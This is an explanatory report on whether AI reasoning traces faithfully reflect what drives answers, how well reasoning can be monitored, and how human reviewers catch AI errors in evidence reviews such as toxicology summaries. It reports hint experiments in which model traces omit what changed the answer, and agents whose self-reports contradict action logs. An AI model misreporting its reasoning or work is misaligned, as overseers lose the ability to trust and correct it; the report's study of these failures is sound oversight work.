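A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. In principle, a toxicologist could read the trace for statement 140 and find where the model misread the table. This works only if the trace includes what influenced the answer.

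*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., May 2025) reports the best-known test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the method and repeats it on newer models. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the model's written reasoning, or trace, acknowledges the hint. In Chen et al.'s tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length and detail are not evidence that it is complete.

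Young tested 12 open-weight models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer and changed the model's choice in 10,276 cases. The traces acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases overall, with a range from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate, but the kind of hint made a large difference:

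| The hint | Share of traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79% |

Models least often acknowledged the hints that most resemble ordinary working material. An assistant that summarises studies of substance X may well have last year's draft in its prompt, or an email in which a senior toxicologist mentions a NOAEL of 10. If the model takes its figure from the email instead of the table, its written reasoning may describe a careful reading of the table and omit the email.

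The exact percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in the original one, and Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same 10,276 cases with a different automatic method gave 83% instead of 70%. All the tests also use exam questions, where a hint is obviously out of place. Young cites another study, of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, traces would be least informative about the ordinary, useful material that shapes most answers.

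Other researchers test whether a model needed the steps it wrote. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) covers 16 frontier models and counts a step as necessary if the answer depends on it. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model trained to reason, needed 74% to 88% of its steps on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical exam questions. The main tests were judging the sentiment of reviews and solving school mathematics problems, which current models can often do without writing anything down. It isn't surprising, then, that they didn't need most of the steps. The medical result is more worrying for toxicology, although it comes from one model.

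However, Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model then does. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it concerns whether the model's later behaviour matches its reasoning, not whether the reasoning lists everything that affected an answer. Still, it is consistent with the higher rates in Young's study, and together the two findings make it hard to dismiss written reasoning as made up.

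OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that written reasoning will become a weaker basis for monitoring as models get more intelligent, partly because they can do more without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models, where several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

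### Most customers see a summary

A company that uses a commercial model usually doesn't get the full reasoning trace. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's recent Claude models show users a summary instead. With open-weight models, like those in Young's study, the company can get the raw text.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says that such a summary may leave out hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For statement 140, the raw trace might include "the columns look misaligned, so this could be 1 or 10", while the summary might report only that the model identified the NOAEL in a table. A toxicologist would want to see the omitted line. Li and colleagues did not measure how often such omissions happen.

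Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 88% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models may simply keep their final answers short. In either case, a company that archives only the answer loses most of these mentions. A company that archives a vendor's summary of the reasoning should label it as a summary, or an inspector may mistake it for the model's full reasoning.

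### A faithful trace is not always a useful one

Even if a trace were completely faithful, a reviewer might not be able to use it. Li and colleagues argue that researchers need separate evidence for two claims that are often confused. The first is that the trace reflects the computation behind the answer. The second, which they call monitorability, is that a given reviewer, human or automatic, can use the trace and the answer to detect a particular problem.

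The researchers support this with two case studies. In the first, models looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code and wrote down their reasoning. The researchers found an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random signals changed between 5 and 11. They take this as evidence that this step in the written reasoning had some connection to the model's computation. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the written reasoning, the answer and a reference solution. For the main model, the jury was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

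In one of these cases, a model argued that hidden null characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this coherent explanation, but the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen that way. Seeing the mistake required knowing how the functions work, and a more faithful trace of the model's reasoning wouldn't have helped.

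The other case study also used hints. A monitoring model had to tell whether a false appeal to an expert had changed an answer, and it was right in all 22 cases. But checking whether the final answer matched the hint worked just as well, so the result doesn't show that the trace was useful. About 73% of the traces mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed, so nobody could say whether the traces were faithful.

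The evidence in the first case is thin because removing the signal had only a borderline significant effect. It doesn't show that those traces were faithful, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their argument doesn't depend on faithfulness, because a reviewer can miss an error that a faithful trace lays out in full, and can catch an error with the help of a trace that gives the wrong reasons.

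The company with the 200 statements therefore can't yet offer "we review the model's reasoning" as evidence of anything. Li and colleagues want anyone who makes such a claim to specify which text they looked at, what they conclude from it, and which links in the argument they tested rather than assumed. If the company can show that its toxicologists find more wrong doses when they have the traces, it could use the traces for that purpose without claiming that they explain how the model works.

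### Does any of this matter if someone checks the source?

A practical toxicologist might object that page 34 gives either 1 or 10, and if the model's statement agrees with the page, it doesn't matter whether the model read the page, remembered the number or guessed it.

This objection is right for single facts. Khan and Bhuyan worry that post-rationalization defeats a careful reader's check, because the reader finds the expected words in the cited passage and is reassured. But in their example, the words were there only because the researchers had added them. In a real study report, "10 mg per kg" might appear in a list of dose groups, and a toxicologist who reads the passage properly will see that it doesn't report that the dose caused no harm. If the passage does support the statement, the company can use it to defend the statement.

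The objection assumes that someone makes the comparison every time. Wallat and colleagues want faithful citations so that users can judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, and this matters most for statements whose sources nobody opens. Suppose the company checks 20 of the 200 statements and finds no errors. If the model takes its numbers from the cited pages, that result is mildly reassuring about the other 180. If it answers from training when it can, the result may depend on which statements were in the sample, because the model might be right about effects that many papers describe and wrong about a dose that appears in only one report.

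The objection is also weaker when the auditor is checking how evidence was selected, because no citation leads to the two-year study that the summary of substance X left out. The closest criterion that Wallat and colleagues propose is comprehensiveness, which requires citations to cover the key points in an answer. A reviewer applying it would notice an uncited dose in the summary, but the criterion doesn't cover evidence the summary omitted.

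Weighing evidence raises a similar problem. In Bassan and colleagues' work, ChatGPT switched between starting doses of 100 and 300 mg per kg. A trace from one run could have given sensible reasons for 300 without showing that the next run would choose 100. Newer models are better at finding and reading papers but may still be weak at judging what matters. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the model as strong at literature review but poorly calibrated on the relative importance of details.

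An auditor who asks why the assistant left out the two-year study may therefore get a reason that had nothing to do with the omission. For example, the auditor might read in the trace that the study was excluded because it used only male rats, when the model had followed an old draft that didn't mention the study. The company might then add a rule about single-sex studies and leave the old draft in the prompt, where it would affect the next summary too.

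Defenders of the objection reply that an auditor needs a good reason for the model's decision, which doesn't have to be the model's real reason. If the protocol excludes single-sex studies and this study used only males, the exclusion is justified however the model reached it. Auditors treat people's reasons in much the same way, since a toxicologist may also think of the written reason for excluding a study after deciding to exclude it.

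This reply works well for one study that a person can read and judge afresh, but less well for 3,000 abstracts that the assistant discarded overnight. Nobody will reread all of them, so the auditor has to infer from the stated reasons how the assistant selects studies. If those reasons don't describe its selection process, the auditor can approve the reasons given for 50 abstracts and still learn little about the rest.

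### The model's account and the software's record

For checking what the system did, an auditor has a better source than the model's written reasoning: a log of actions. The surrounding software writes this log as each action happens, recording details such as the searches the system ran, the results it received and the files it opened. The model might write "I searched three databases and found no long-term studies" when the log shows a single query in one database.

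VERITAS, a 2025 study cited by Khan and Bhuyan, found that the reasoning of two search agents did not always agree with the searches they had run, the information they had retrieved or the answers they gave. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, so it covers more than the system's written reasoning.

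Whether a record is a log or part of the model's own account depends on who writes it. Some agents have a notebook or progress file in which the model reports what it has done. This file may look like a log, but it can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the model's account. For regulated work, the software should record each search and file access directly rather than rely on the model to report them.

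A log of this kind can answer much of the question about the missing two-year study:

| What the log shows | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| No query that could have found the study | The search was too narrow |
| The search found it, but someone or something discarded it at screening | A person or the model excluded it, and the entry shows which |
| The study passed screening, but the system never opened the file | The pipeline failed, perhaps because the article was behind a paywall |
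| The system opened the file, but none of its passages reached the prompt | Retrieval ranked other passages higher |
| Passages from the study were in the prompt, but the summary doesn't mention it | The model left it out, and the log doesn't show why |

Most of these causes are faults in the search or the software, which the auditor can find without reading the model's reasoning. The reasoning trace is worth keeping for cases where the model itself made the selection, either at screening or while writing. If the trace mentions a shifted table or an old draft, the auditor has something specific to check. A trace that mentions nothing unusual is much weaker evidence, because a large minority of traces in the hint experiments left out what had changed the answer.

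The auditor can also test a stated reason. If the stated reason for discarding the two-year study is that it used only male rats, the auditor can first check whether the assistant kept other studies that used only males. The auditor can then edit a copy of the abstract so that it reports both sexes, and run the screening again several times. If the assistant keeps discarding the study, the sex of the rats probably wasn't the real reason, and the toxicologist should look again at every other study discarded on those stated grounds.

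## Do reviewers catch the errors when they are tested?

A log can show that the toxicologist opened page 34, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong dose there. To test this, researchers give people AI output with known errors and count how many they catch. Most participants so far have been doctors or members of the public, and none of the experiments below used toxicologists or regulatory documents. In one experiment, participants checked details that a model had extracted from articles, which is close to the toxicologist's task.

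### Checking extracted answers with three kinds of help

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, recruited 162 people in the US through a crowdsourcing website. Each participant checked tables of details from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. The tables had five fields: where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding, and the recommended actions. Each person marked 15 answers as correct or incorrect, and about 30% of the answers were wrong.

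The participants worked in three groups of 54. One group could open the full article as a PDF. The second saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct judgments only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
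| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The first two rows show that explanations cut the time by almost half, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The acceptance rate in the third row is worrying because only about 70 of every 100 answers were correct, so a group that accepted 86.5% must have accepted at least 16 or 17 of the 30 wrong ones.

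A little algebra gives an approximate catch rate for each group. Let *m* be the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Acceptance counts the correct answers they accepted plus the wrong answers they accepted. Accuracy counts the same correct answers plus the wrong answers they rejected. Subtracting one from the other removes the correct answers:

acceptance − accuracy = 0.30*m* − 0.30(1 − *m*)

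*m* = (acceptance + 0.30 − accuracy) / 0.60

For the group with explanations, *m* is (0.865 + 0.30 − 0.808) / 0.60, or about 0.60, so these people caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. The same formula gives about 74% for the full article and 81% for the passages. These catch rates are estimates calculated here from the published averages, not values from the paper, and they assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. In round numbers, they look like this:

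| Out of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 17 | 19 |

Overall accuracy hides the gap because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. People with explanations almost never rejected a correct answer, which offset many of the wrong ones they accepted. In a toxicology summary, rejecting a correct dose takes a few minutes of rechecking, while accepting a wrong one can make an exposure limit wrong by a factor of ten. Overall accuracy would be even less informative if errors were rarer, since a reviewer who approved everything without reading would score 95% when 5% of statements were wrong.

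The paper's separate analysis of the wrong answers is consistent with this estimate. People given explanations did significantly worse on those answers than either of the other groups, and the differences were large. The seven-point gap between the group given the passages and the group given the full article may be due to chance.

The participants' confidence did not reveal the problem, because it was practically the same in all three groups. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore be a poor substitute for testing them. People with explanations also rated the AI as more trustworthy, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other two groups.

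For short answers, such as a location, the kind of help people had made no clear difference to their accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article judged significantly more accurately than people with explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A dose is a short answer, but the claim "caused no harm" summarises everything the study measured, so a passage about the rats' body weight can't confirm it.

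Irons and colleagues interpret the result using older research on automation. Software that gathers information usually helps people, but software that also recommends a decision can make them less aware of what is happening in the task and more likely to miss the software's errors. The passages only provided information, while the explanations also gave a conclusion.

There are good reasons not to apply the 40% directly to regulated work. The researchers told the explaining model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But they described the explanation to participants as a check by "a different AI", so people took a one-sided justification for an independent opinion. Participants also couldn't open the article to check the answer, as a toxicologist with a working link could. Explanations that give the case for and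 against an answer might also do less damage. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which such explanations reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it.

In other ways, the catch rates may be too high. The researchers left out articles for which a participant had hardly opened the supporting material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The figures therefore don't cover reviewers who approve 40 statements without opening a link. Many of the errors were also easier to see than a 10 in place of a 1. The model's real answers had all been correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, for example placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, or replacing motion-activated cameras on the ground with drones carrying thermal cameras. Even with the whole article available, people missed about a quarter of such errors in a session that lasted 17 minutes on average.

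### Explanations for people who can judge them

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with specialists. In it, 101 US radiologists assessed 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

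Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of this gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where help could have mattered, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

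How often the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model is more relevant to reviewers. They did so in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% with a single diagnosis. With the list of alternatives, they gave the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The list seems to have discouraged critical thinking, though one might expect it to do the opposite. The evidence is thin, since GPT-4 got only four of the 20 cases wrong in the step-by-step format. Some radiologists would also have made the same wrong diagnosis without help.

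The step-by-step reasoning did not make the radiologists noticeably more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, whereas the explanations in the CSIRO experiment made people much more likely to accept a wrong answer. The most likely reason is that the radiologists had the scan and the training to check each step against it, while the CSIRO participants had only the explanation. A toxicologist who reads a model's explanation with page 34 open is in a similar position to the radiologists, but one who reads it instead of opening the page is in the same position as the CSIRO participants, despite their training.

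### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Neither experiment tested professionals with the safeguard that regulated companies rely on most, an answer with links to its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in total. For every question, the procedure was the same:

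1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The software showed the answer of CORA, a RAG system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout, with the guideline or textbook passages it cited. Relevant sentences were highlighted.
3. The physician rated each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer.
4. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones, so the help was clearly worth having on average. How they responded to CORA depended strongly on whether they thought a citation supported it:

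| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row comes closest to a catch rate here, although it covers only physicians who already knew the right answer. Nearly all of them kept that answer when they saw no support for CORA's wrong one, but about two-thirds gave it up when they thought they saw support.

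The groups in that row are small, and the 35% is compatible with a true rate from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly choose which wrong answers came with convincing citations. Uncertainty about a difficult question may lead a physician both to read a passage generously and to give up the original answer. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show that the citations caused physicians to change their minds.

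Apparent support is a sensible reason to trust an answer, so it would be wrong to call the physicians careless. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But apparent support is misleading when a passage is on the right subject and doesn't establish the point. In the report on substance X, a sentence such as "animals at 10 mg per kg appeared healthy throughout" might seem to confirm statement 140, but the animals could still have had liver changes that nobody could see until the study was over.

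These physicians also checked more thoroughly than many reviewers would. They had to rate every cited passage before continuing, and a language model had already highlighted the relevant sentences. Requiring toxicologists to open every link would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of error. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that show whether a source proves an answer or is only about the same subject.

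The physicians committed to an answer before they saw the model's, an advantage that a reviewer of a finished draft lacks. A company could do the same for the most important numbers by having the toxicologist read the NOAEL from the table before the software shows the AI's value. It is an open question whether this would help, because every physician in the study answered first.

### Training and experience

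Training reviewers may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases with optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which about 70% consulted. One group's advice was free of errors, while the other's contained deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. The group given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

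In the trial, trained physicians did not fully make up for the planted errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless. The trial also compares bad advice with good advice, so part of the difference may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. Conditions may be worse in practice than in a trial. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists long shifts and reduced vigilance on difficult cases among the factors that could make physicians more likely to accept advice uncritically.

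Comparing people who receive wrong AI advice with people who have no AI shows whether the advice makes them less accurate or just fails to help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without any. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is a reason to link a dose to the table cell that contains it instead of to a 300-page report, even if the reviewer could find the number in either.

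Experience helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell steeply at every level of experience:

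| Radiologists' experience | Usual share of correct ratings | Share when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

By the time the toxicologist reaches statement 140, they too have seen a long run of correct output. But a mammogram rating is a matter of degree, so a reader can easily be swayed towards the neighbouring category, whereas the number in a table is either 1 or 10. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how a toxicologist might respond when the assistant calls a liver change an adaptation than to how they would respond to a wrong dose.

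*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not eliminate the effect.

All of these experiments presented people with many more errors than a good system makes. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations by pathologists. The paper counts 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total, as harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That percentage is low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. The harm rate is 10% when calculated over the 120 observations where the AI was wrong, which is a better measure of how pathologists handle the AI's errors.

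Ten per cent is still far better than the mammogram results and is evidence against the idea that specialists simply follow the AI. It probably understates the full miss rate, because a strict count of harm would exclude cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. In both imaging studies, the AI also produced, or appeared to produce, a classification rather than prose, so reviewers did not have to resist a fluent argument.

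### Showing the evidence claim by claim

If passages work better than explanations, a more detailed display of the evidence might work even better. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits the AI's answer and the source papers into single claims and matches them. It also lists relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer, which ordinary links can't do.

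Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars missions. One draft compared the papers and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface with links from sentences to the source text for the other. The order of the interfaces varied between participants.

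People trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links, averaging 3.68 compared with 4.22 on a 7-point scale, a statistically significant difference. Yet they kept about as much of the draft. The researchers measured reliance by the similarity between the draft and the edited version, where 1 means no edits. It averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

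More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the four papers were 11 to 16 pages each. The system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, and participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use than the ordinary interface. One participant wrote that they had depended on the AI more because time was short. The researchers had already excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the interface and some who did not engage with it because the responses were slow. The remaining 26 were probably the more diligent participants.

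Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not plant errors or count those that remained, so these results don't show whether PaperTrail's claim-by-claim evidence helps people catch errors. To calculate the similarity score, they divided the number of words a person added, deleted or replaced by the length of the longer version, then subtracted the result from 1. If a draft has 150 words that count towards the score and a toxicologist changes only "10" to "1", the score is 1 − 1/150, or 0.993. That looks like almost total reliance on the draft, even though the toxicologist fixed the most important error. Someone who rewrote half the draft for style would score far lower without correcting anything. The study did find that doubting a model does not necessarily lead people to change more of its text, at least when they are in a hurry.

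A different display did improve performance. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, asked 18 people to check summaries of 60 news articles using three layouts. All three split the summary into claims, labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and highlighted the relevant sentences. The layouts differed only in how they arranged the articles. One was a plain list, one placed articles by their relevance to the summary and the part of it they matched, and one was a map with similar articles close together.

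People averaged 6.33 correct answers out of ten with the list and 8.61 with each of the other layouts. With the layout based on the summary, they also took 8.2 minutes instead of 12.3 and found the work less demanding. This is good evidence that the design of a review screen matters, because people became both faster and more accurate.

The gains were mostly in judging relevance, which seven of the ten questions tested. For example, the share of people who correctly identified the topics in the collection rose by more than 70 percentage points. The layout of the articles had no significant overall effect on whether people found contradicted or unsupported claims. That may be because every layout showed the same labels on the claims. The study didn't test whether people notice when a label is wrong.

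For substance X, a map of the documents might show that the summary draws on the 90-day studies and ignores a group of studies on reproduction. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this use with a summary that covered the business articles in a collection but left out a cluster of 26 science articles. The map would not reveal the missing two-year study, because it can only show documents that the search has found.

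### From the experiments to a toxicologist's review

Two findings seem likely to apply to toxicologists too. Whoever the reviewers are, their overall accuracy can be high even if they catch few errors, as long as most of the answers they check are correct. Lay people and physicians both accepted wrong answers more readily when something on the screen seemed to support those answers, and toxicologists probably would too.

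This affects how a company should use automatic checks. A second model that marks statement 140 as doubtful gives the toxicologist a reason to look closely. The same model may also mark 150 other statements as supported, and those labels could have the same effect as the explanations in the CSIRO experiment. A cautious design would show the warnings and the source passages but hide the "supported" labels until the toxicologist has made a decision. None of the experiments described here tested that design.

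The catch rate itself is much harder to predict. Toxicologists know the subject, can open the study report and sign their names to the result, so they may well do better than paid volunteers reading about wildlife. But the participants in these experiments judged between 6 and 50 items, often in less than half an hour. Nobody had to review 200 statements containing perhaps two or three errors, after months in which the assistant had nearly always been right. People may look less carefully when they rarely find errors, and experiments with a 30% error rate can't measure that.

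The planted errors were also mostly wrong answers to questions with a known right answer, which are only part of what goes wrong in a toxicology summary. A reviewer of substance X also has to notice a dropped hedge, a faulty unit conversion or a study of a related chemical mistaken for one of X, and none of these experiments measured separately how often reviewers catch such errors. They also didn't test whether a second reviewer finds what the first one missed, or whether having to sign makes people more careful. Studies of ordinary work can fill some of these gaps, although the people in them seldom know how many errors there were to find.

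A company could run the missing experiment itself by planting errors of each kind in a summary that its experts had already checked thoroughly, then giving copies to toxicologists who had not seen it. Some would get the source passages, others the passages and a model's explanation, and all could open the full reports. For each group, the company would count the planted errors caught, the correct statements wrongly rejected, and the links never opened.

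## What happens when human review is part of ordinary work?

Researchers can study human review in ordinary work, where nobody plants errors, by having independent judges check the finished work and compare it with work that people did alone. This method suits evidence reviews well because the judges can check most entries in an extraction table against the original studies.

### A model and a reviewer compared with people alone

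The closest match to the toxicologist's job comes from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, who ran a comparison inside six systematic reviews that were already under way. For one set of tables, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. For the other, people did all the work in the usual way. Judges who did not know which method they were looking at then assessed 9,341 data items from 63 studies:

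| | Model, then a human check | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Items that were correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the required data that the table contained | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the table's entries that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI work checked by people was slightly more accurate and took a median of 41 minutes less per study, although the group found it hard to track time consistently. The difference in major errors could easily be due to chance.

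Nearly everything in the tables was right, but about one required item in ten was missing, and missing items were the most common error with both methods. They are also hard for a reviewer to notice, because the reviewer has no entry to compare with the source and no link to open. If major errors were as common in the summary of substance X, about five of its 200 statements would still contain one after review.

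The two methods agreed on only 77% of items, though each was right about 90% of the time. Unless the judges were stricter about agreement than about accuracy, the methods must have made most of their errors on different items. Comparing two independent extractions would then expose many errors that checking a single one misses.

These are all errors that remained after review, and calculating a catch rate also requires the number of errors before review. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1* (Baser, 2026) describes a study that allows a rough estimate. The study covered 12,814 extractions from 107 randomised trials. Claude 3.5 alone was right 96.2% of the time, people alone 95.3%, and people with the model's help 97.9%, while extraction time fell from 86.9 minutes to 14.7. If the assisted group started from the same output as the model alone, its work cut the error rate from 3.8% to 2.1%, a net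 removal of about 45% of the model's errors. That percentage is calculated from the averages, and people may have caught more errors while adding some of their own. It is well below the catch rates estimated for the CSIRO volunteers who had the source text, perhaps because a good model's mistakes are harder to see than planted ones.

Reviewers have much more to correct with other tools and subjects. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a 2026 case study in health economics, reports that an AI tool extracted 73% of items correctly and 13% incorrectly. It got 25% of cost data wrong, possibly because papers report costs in many different ways. Old toxicology reports may pose the same problem. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that half of the extractions by Elicit, a commercial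 research assistant, only partly matched a human reviewer's or deviated from them. The conference abstract *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* (2026) reports extraction accuracy from 30% to 81% across platforms, so a good result with one product is a poor guide to how another will perform.

The broadest assessment comes from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, which examined 115 studies published up to July 2025. Its *Generative AI for Systematic Literature Reviews* found the evidence strongest for screening abstracts and extracting structured data with a person in the loop, and weakest for judging a study's risk of bias. The task force did not support leaving any task to AI alone. Avis et al. (2026) reached a similar view after trying AI tools on 19 products of a working evidence service for development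 and diplomacy. The tools helped in the early stages of research but were of limited use for complex questions.

### Where the saved time goes

The UK government commissioned a comparison that recorded the hours for each phase of a review. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, gave two junior researchers the same brief about technology and productivity. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two search tools:

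| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

AI reduced the total time by 23%, but selecting studies and revising the draft took longer with AI, which offset almost a third of the time saved on analysis, search and writing. The researcher without AI selected studies faster because they had needed to open the papers during the search. The government partners also thought this researcher's first draft was better.

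This is a case study, as Egan and colleagues acknowledge, with one person in each arm and tools from early 2024. The finished reviews were of similar quality but shared only 4 of 38 references. Two careful people with the same instructions can evidently find different evidence, which makes it hard to say what either missed.

Missed evidence was also a problem in a time-and-motion study of 234 publications that Baser summarises. People working with AI took about half as long as people working alone and were right more often (97.0% compared with 90.1%), but they found less of the eligible evidence (80.6% compared with 88.7%). The fully automated version saved 81% of the time but found only 48.4% of the evidence. Baser considers a process that misses half the evidence to be a different study rather than a cheaper version of the same one.

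An AI tool can also keep irrelevant reports, which wastes reviewers' time but doesn't lose evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review of treatments for brittle bone disease, GPT-4o and human reviewers screened the same 294 records. GPT-4o kept 52 reports and the human reviewers kept 18. GPT-4o took only seconds per abstract, but a person who relied on it would have had to sort through dozens of extra reports.

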